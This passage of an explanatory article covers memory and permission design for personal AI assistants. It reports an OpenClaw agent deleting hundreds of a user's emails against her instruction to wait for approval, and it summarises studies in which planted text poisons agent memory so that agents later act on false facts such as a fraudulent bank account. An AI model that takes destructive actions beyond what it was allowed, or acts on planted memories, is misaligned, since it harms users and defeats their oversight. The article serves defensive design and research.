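| A fact in memory | "The print shop delivers on Thursdays" | Ana or the assistant | What the model proposes |
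| A permission record | Replies to the print shop about deliveries, until 31 January | Only Ana, on a screen the assistant can't operate | Whether the software shows a prompt |
| A routine | "Every Friday, list my overdue invoices" | Ana, or the assistant with her approval | When the assistant works |

### A remembered yes

Suppose Ana approves a €640 payment to the print shop, and the assistant saves the sentence "Ana is fine with paying the print shop." This is roughly true as a record of that one approval, but as a permission it would cover far more than she agreed to, because it has no amount, account number or end date. The model also chose the words, and it could have saved the same sentence after reading an email in which a stranger claimed that Ana had agreed.

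The software should therefore check only its own records for permissions, and the model should have no tool for changing those records. The remembered sentence may still lead the model to propose a payment, but Ana gets the usual approval card.

Keeping permissions separate from memory also lets Ana withdraw them. If she deletes a rule from her settings, the software stops applying it at once, but the assistant can retrieve a sentence from memory long after she has changed her mind. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) studies this problem in memory systems when nobody is attacking the user, and suggests checking whether an entry is still valid before the agent sees it.

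An automated reviewer needs the same separation. Claude Code's reviewer, for example, reads a file of the user's lasting instructions. If the assistant can add to such a file, the reviewer might later mistake the assistant's own note for Ana's consent.

Remembered restrictions are safer than remembered permissions, since a note such as "Ana wants to see every email to her largest client" can only add approval prompts. But the note works only if the model has it when it's needed and follows it.

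### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that OpenClaw had begun deleting her email against her instructions. According to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), she had asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent removed hundreds of emails. She sent it several messages telling it to stop, then ran to the computer hosting it and shut down its processes.

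Yue blamed compaction, in which the software replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary because a model can work from only a limited amount of text at a time. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that the instruction was only in the chat, where compaction could drop it.

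Her explanation is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it. TechCrunch said in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* that it could not independently verify what happened to the inbox. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and she wondered whether she had missed one.

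The agent's own account is weak evidence of whether it lost Yue's instruction during compaction. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that when she asked whether it remembered the instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question had just repeated the instruction, so the answer doesn't show that the instruction had survived compaction. A model's later explanation also isn't a record of the text it was working from when it acted. The summary that replaced her conversation would be much better evidence.

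Whatever the cause, no software check was in place to hold the deletions until Yue approved them. She had only asked the model to seek approval. A software check doesn't depend on the conversation, so compaction can't remove it. The screenshot Willison describes shows the agent deleting emails by running commands, which the current version of OpenClaw can hold for approval.

Users should also be able to stop an agent without relying on the model. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to the plain message "stop". But someone watching her inbox disappear is unlikely to think about exact wording, so a button that halts the software is safer. Engadget reports that OpenAI plans an activity view for Dots where users can see current work and stop tasks.

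Afterwards, the agent wrote a "hard rule" into its memory file that it must show a plan and get approval before any bulk operation. This is an improvement on a chat message because the file survives compaction. But the rule is still an instruction to the model, and the agent can edit the file.

### How a false fact comes back

An assistant can acquire a memory without anyone asking it to remember something. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways in which agents store information:

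- They follow an explicit instruction to save it.
- They apply a general policy, such as saving anything relevant.
- They keep parts of a conversation during compaction.
- They turn a finished task into a procedure for next time.

The researchers found that agents typically store an entry without checking it, and that current systems have no robust way to track where it came from. Compaction can mix Ana's words with a stranger's, and the assistant later treats the result as existing knowledge when it retrieves it. In tests on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, attempts to plant false memories succeeded about half the time on average, and more often when an agent saved and retrieved information more readily.

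Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured how long the effects of a misleading text last. They built 155 series of office, travel, banking and chat tasks and ran them with five memory systems. Each task started as a new conversation, so only memory could carry information forward. The researchers planted one misleading text in each series, usually in the first task, and then let the agent continue with its ordinary tasks.

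In series that stayed within one kind of work, the text changed the agent's behaviour in at least one later task in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs, depending on the memory system. When the researchers refined the text for each system, the range rose to 30.1–71.0%. Storing the text wasn't enough to cause harm. Four of the five systems kept some form of it in nearly every run, but it changed the agent's behaviour much less often. Sometimes the system never retrieved the text, and sometimes the model retrieved it but didn't act on it.

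Planted text had less effect when the agents' memory was fuller, but the effect did not always disappear. When the agents started with about 50 ordinary conversations in memory, the planted text had no later effect with one system but still influenced 45% of runs with another.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested separately whether a model saves a false memory, retrieves it and acts on it. They tested six models on 700 pairs of a document and a false claim about the user. They then tried 400 of the claims in new conversations, half of them involving tasks for an agent. The table gives the results for the agent tasks, with the range across models.

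| Stage | Later task related to the false memory | Unrelated task |
|---|---|---|
| The system retrieved the memory | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| The agent acted on it once it was in the model's text | 60–89% | 6–17% |
| All stages succeeded, including saving it | 3–66% | 0–5% |

The wide range in the last row comes largely from the first stage, when the model saves memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5% of the false memories aimed at actions when it managed its own memory, whereas GPT-5.4 saved 97%. When given a false memory, however, Sonnet acted on it in 60% of related tasks, so a model that saves few false memories may still rely too much on its memory later.

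Both studies used simulated tasks, so they don't show how many of these actions a person would have approved. Pulipaka and colleagues also designed their documents to get the false claims saved, and the models date from spring 2026. The difference between related and unrelated tasks is the most useful result for Ana. A false account number for the print shop probably won't affect how the assistant arranges her calendar, but it will probably resurface when the assistant prepares to pay the shop.

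### Approving what the assistant remembers

The most obvious defence is for the assistant to ask Ana before it saves anything. This would help somewhat, because on the first night she could see the new account number together with the email it came from, whereas a month later she may see only the number.

But memory prompts would take up a lot of Ana's attention. If the assistant wanted to save 30 facts a day, she would spend between eight and 17 minutes a day approving them, based on the speeds Hossain and colleagues measured for a short prompt and for the most informative one. She would also find memories harder to judge than actions, since most facts look harmless and their consequences may be weeks away. After approving 20 notes about delivery days and file formats, she could easily approve one containing an account number.

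Asking the user only when the assistant is about to use a fact would take much less time. *PerMIT* (2026) describes a design that separates what the user typed, what the user confirmed and everything else. Information from outside stays untrusted in memory. Before the assistant uses it in a tool call, the software shows the user the exact text, its source and the tool. If the user accepts, the software creates a trusted copy that is valid only for that tool. If Ana confirmed the print shop's new phone number for her address book, the assistant would still have to ask before using it to send a text message.

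If two of the day's 30 facts are used in a payment or a message to someone new, Ana has two careful decisions to make, which would take her about a minute. The other 28 can stay in memory unconfirmed, as long as the software doesn't let them affect anything important.

### Sources, expiry and outsiders' text

Asking at the time of use works only if the software has kept a record of where a fact came from. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) labels items in memory by source, marking the user's own messages as trusted and web pages, tool results and other agents' notes as untrusted. The labels don't show whether something is true, since a stranger's email may be accurate and Ana may type the wrong account number herself.

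The label also has to survive when the assistant rewrites a memory. In *MemLineage* (2026), each entry records the entries it came from, and the software refuses a sensitive action if the information behind it came originally from an outside source. Under such a rule, a summary of Ana's suppliers would still carry a warning about the one account number that came from the unconfirmed email. A strict version would block a lot of normal work, because nearly everything an assistant knows about suppliers comes from them. For Ana, a prompt would be better than a refusal in most cases.

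Recording the source of each memory also helps with cleanup. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a memory entry that records the user's original request, the step that produced the text and the permission under which the agent saved it. If Ana reports an email as fraudulent, the software could use these records to set aside every memory that came from it, including those she has never looked at.

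Expiry is better suited to facts that were once true. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an old policy may help someone check past decisions but shouldn't guide today's task. The print shop's old delivery day could likewise stay on record without affecting next week's order. Expiry is less effective against false facts, which can do harm before they expire. Developers could set unconfirmed details from outside sources to expire quickly, perhaps after a week, and keep what Ana has confirmed for longer.

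False memories don't reliably fade by themselves. In the series that mixed different kinds of work, Yang and colleagues found that the planted text usually lost influence as more tasks went by. But with the memory system Letta, it affected about 15% of tasks even when more than 30 other tasks had come in between.

Developers could also keep outsiders' text out of memory. The simplest way is to instruct the model not to save claims from documents. Pulipaka and colleagues found that with a basic instruction, GPT-5.4 still saved 83.5% of the false memories meant to influence its actions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro saved none. A more refined instruction reduced the rate to 2.5% or less for all six models, but Kimi K2.6's rate rose to 37.5% when the attacker adapted to the defence.

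Filters that screen entries before saving them have a similar weakness. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that such checks are much less effective when the problem goes beyond a directly corrupted entry. "The print shop has a new bank account" is an ordinary business sentence, and no filter can detect from the words alone that it is false.

Software can enforce the separation more firmly. In *PerMIT*, the model that plans actions receives a reference to untrusted text instead of the text itself. Ana's assistant could likewise remember "The print shop emailed about its bank details on Tuesday" and leave the number in the email. If it needed the number later, it would have to reopen the email, where it could check the sender's address. The assistant would be somewhat slower and would know less about Ana's clients, since many of their preferences arrive by email.

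Source records are the most useful of these defences for a personal assistant because the others depend on them to identify which facts came from outside, need a prompt or should expire early. Bank details, passwords and contact addresses should also stay out of general memory, in records the assistant can change only with Ana's approval.

### Memory and routines in a shared workspace

Mistakes in memory can spread further when several people use the same agent. Claude Tag is Anthropic's agent for Slack workplaces. Anyone in a channel can give it a task by mentioning it, and it acts under its own account. Pluto Security, a security vendor that also publishes advice on configuring the product, tested it in 2026 in its own workspace.

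The testers had Claude save a harmless fact in one public channel, and Claude described the note as available "in this channel". Claude later repeated the fact word for word to a different user in another public channel, although that user had never belonged to the first one. It also brought up the fact in answer to a later, open-ended question. A fact saved in a private channel did not appear in a public one.

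Ana could run into this as a freelancer if a client gave her access to its workspace and she asked Claude Tag in a public channel to remember her day rate. People in other departments might then be able to get the rate from Claude. A mistaken note about her bank details could reach them the same way, and they would be even less likely than Ana to know where it came from.

Claude Tag also created routines without approval. One channel member used a single sentence to set up a daily job that ran with the channel's access to other services. Other members could change or pause it. According to Pluto Security, no setting requires approval for new routines, and a routine keeps running after its creator leaves the company unless someone removes that person from the channel. Claude did refuse to create a routine when the request came from text inside a support ticket.

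These are one vendor's tests of a public beta, and they don't measure how often such problems occur. But they show why a routine needs its own approval card that lists its schedule, the accounts it can use and an end date. A routine can act on a bad memory every morning. Approving a routine should authorize only the timing of the assistant's work. If Ana sets up a Friday routine to prepare supplier payments, each payment still needs the approval it would need on any other day.

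Pluto Security also quotes Anthropic's documentation as calling an administrator's written instructions "guidance, not an enforced guardrail". Yue's instruction in the chat had the same limitation.

### What users can inspect and delete

Users have only limited control over what these products remember.

| Product | What someone can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Duet | Delete the conversation history, reset the memory or delete the account | What Duet learned from an app stays in memory after the user disconnects the app |
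| Dots | Ask the Dot not to use certain information, or delete the whole Dot | Deleting a Dot leaves the chats, files and memories that ChatGPT saved separately |
| Claude Tag | Members can read and correct memories by talking to Claude, and administrators can edit the files | A member who isn't an administrator can't edit the files directly |
| OpenClaw | Edit the agent's files on the user's own computer | Anything the user overlooks in another file |

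Help Net Security reports that Duet may retain information from an app after the user disconnects it. If Ana disconnects her accounting program, Duet can't fetch new figures, but it may still remember that she was late with her tax in October. Resetting the memory would remove that, along with everything useful Duet has learned about her clients. A disconnect screen could list what Duet has retained from the app and offer to delete it.

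As of early December, users could not delete individual memories from a Dot, according to Engadget. Ana could tell her Dot not to use the false account number, but she would again be relying on the model to follow an instruction. To be sure the number was gone, she would have to delete the Dot and start over with a new one.

Even deleting single entries may not be enough, because agents copy what they remember. After acting on a false memory, an agent may save a note about what it did, which puts the false fact in two places. In Yang and colleagues' tests with the unrefined text, such copies were involved in 18% to 40% of the later tasks in which the planted text came back. A delete button should therefore also find entries derived from the deleted one, which again requires the software to record where each entry came from.

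### The print shop's next invoice

Ana refused the payment to the new account and paid the print shop as usual. But on the night the email arrived, the assistant had saved "The print shop's bank details have changed" with the new number, and her refusal didn't remove that note. A month later, the next invoice arrived from the shop's real address. The assistant found the note and proposed a payment to the new account.

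The invoice, amount and due date are all genuine. If the card shows only the supplier's name and "Account: from saved details", Ana has no reason to connect the payment with the email she rejected, because the saved details look like her own records. An automated reviewer might also let the payment through, since she asked the assistant to prepare this month's supplier payments.

With source records, the card could show which email the number came from and that she refused a payment to the same account last month. It would be even better if the assistant had set the note aside when she refused, because then it would never have proposed the new payment.

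Even if the software kept no sources, comparing the account with Ana's past payments would still flag it as new. But if she approved the payment even once, the false account would become part of her payment history and the warning would no longer appear.
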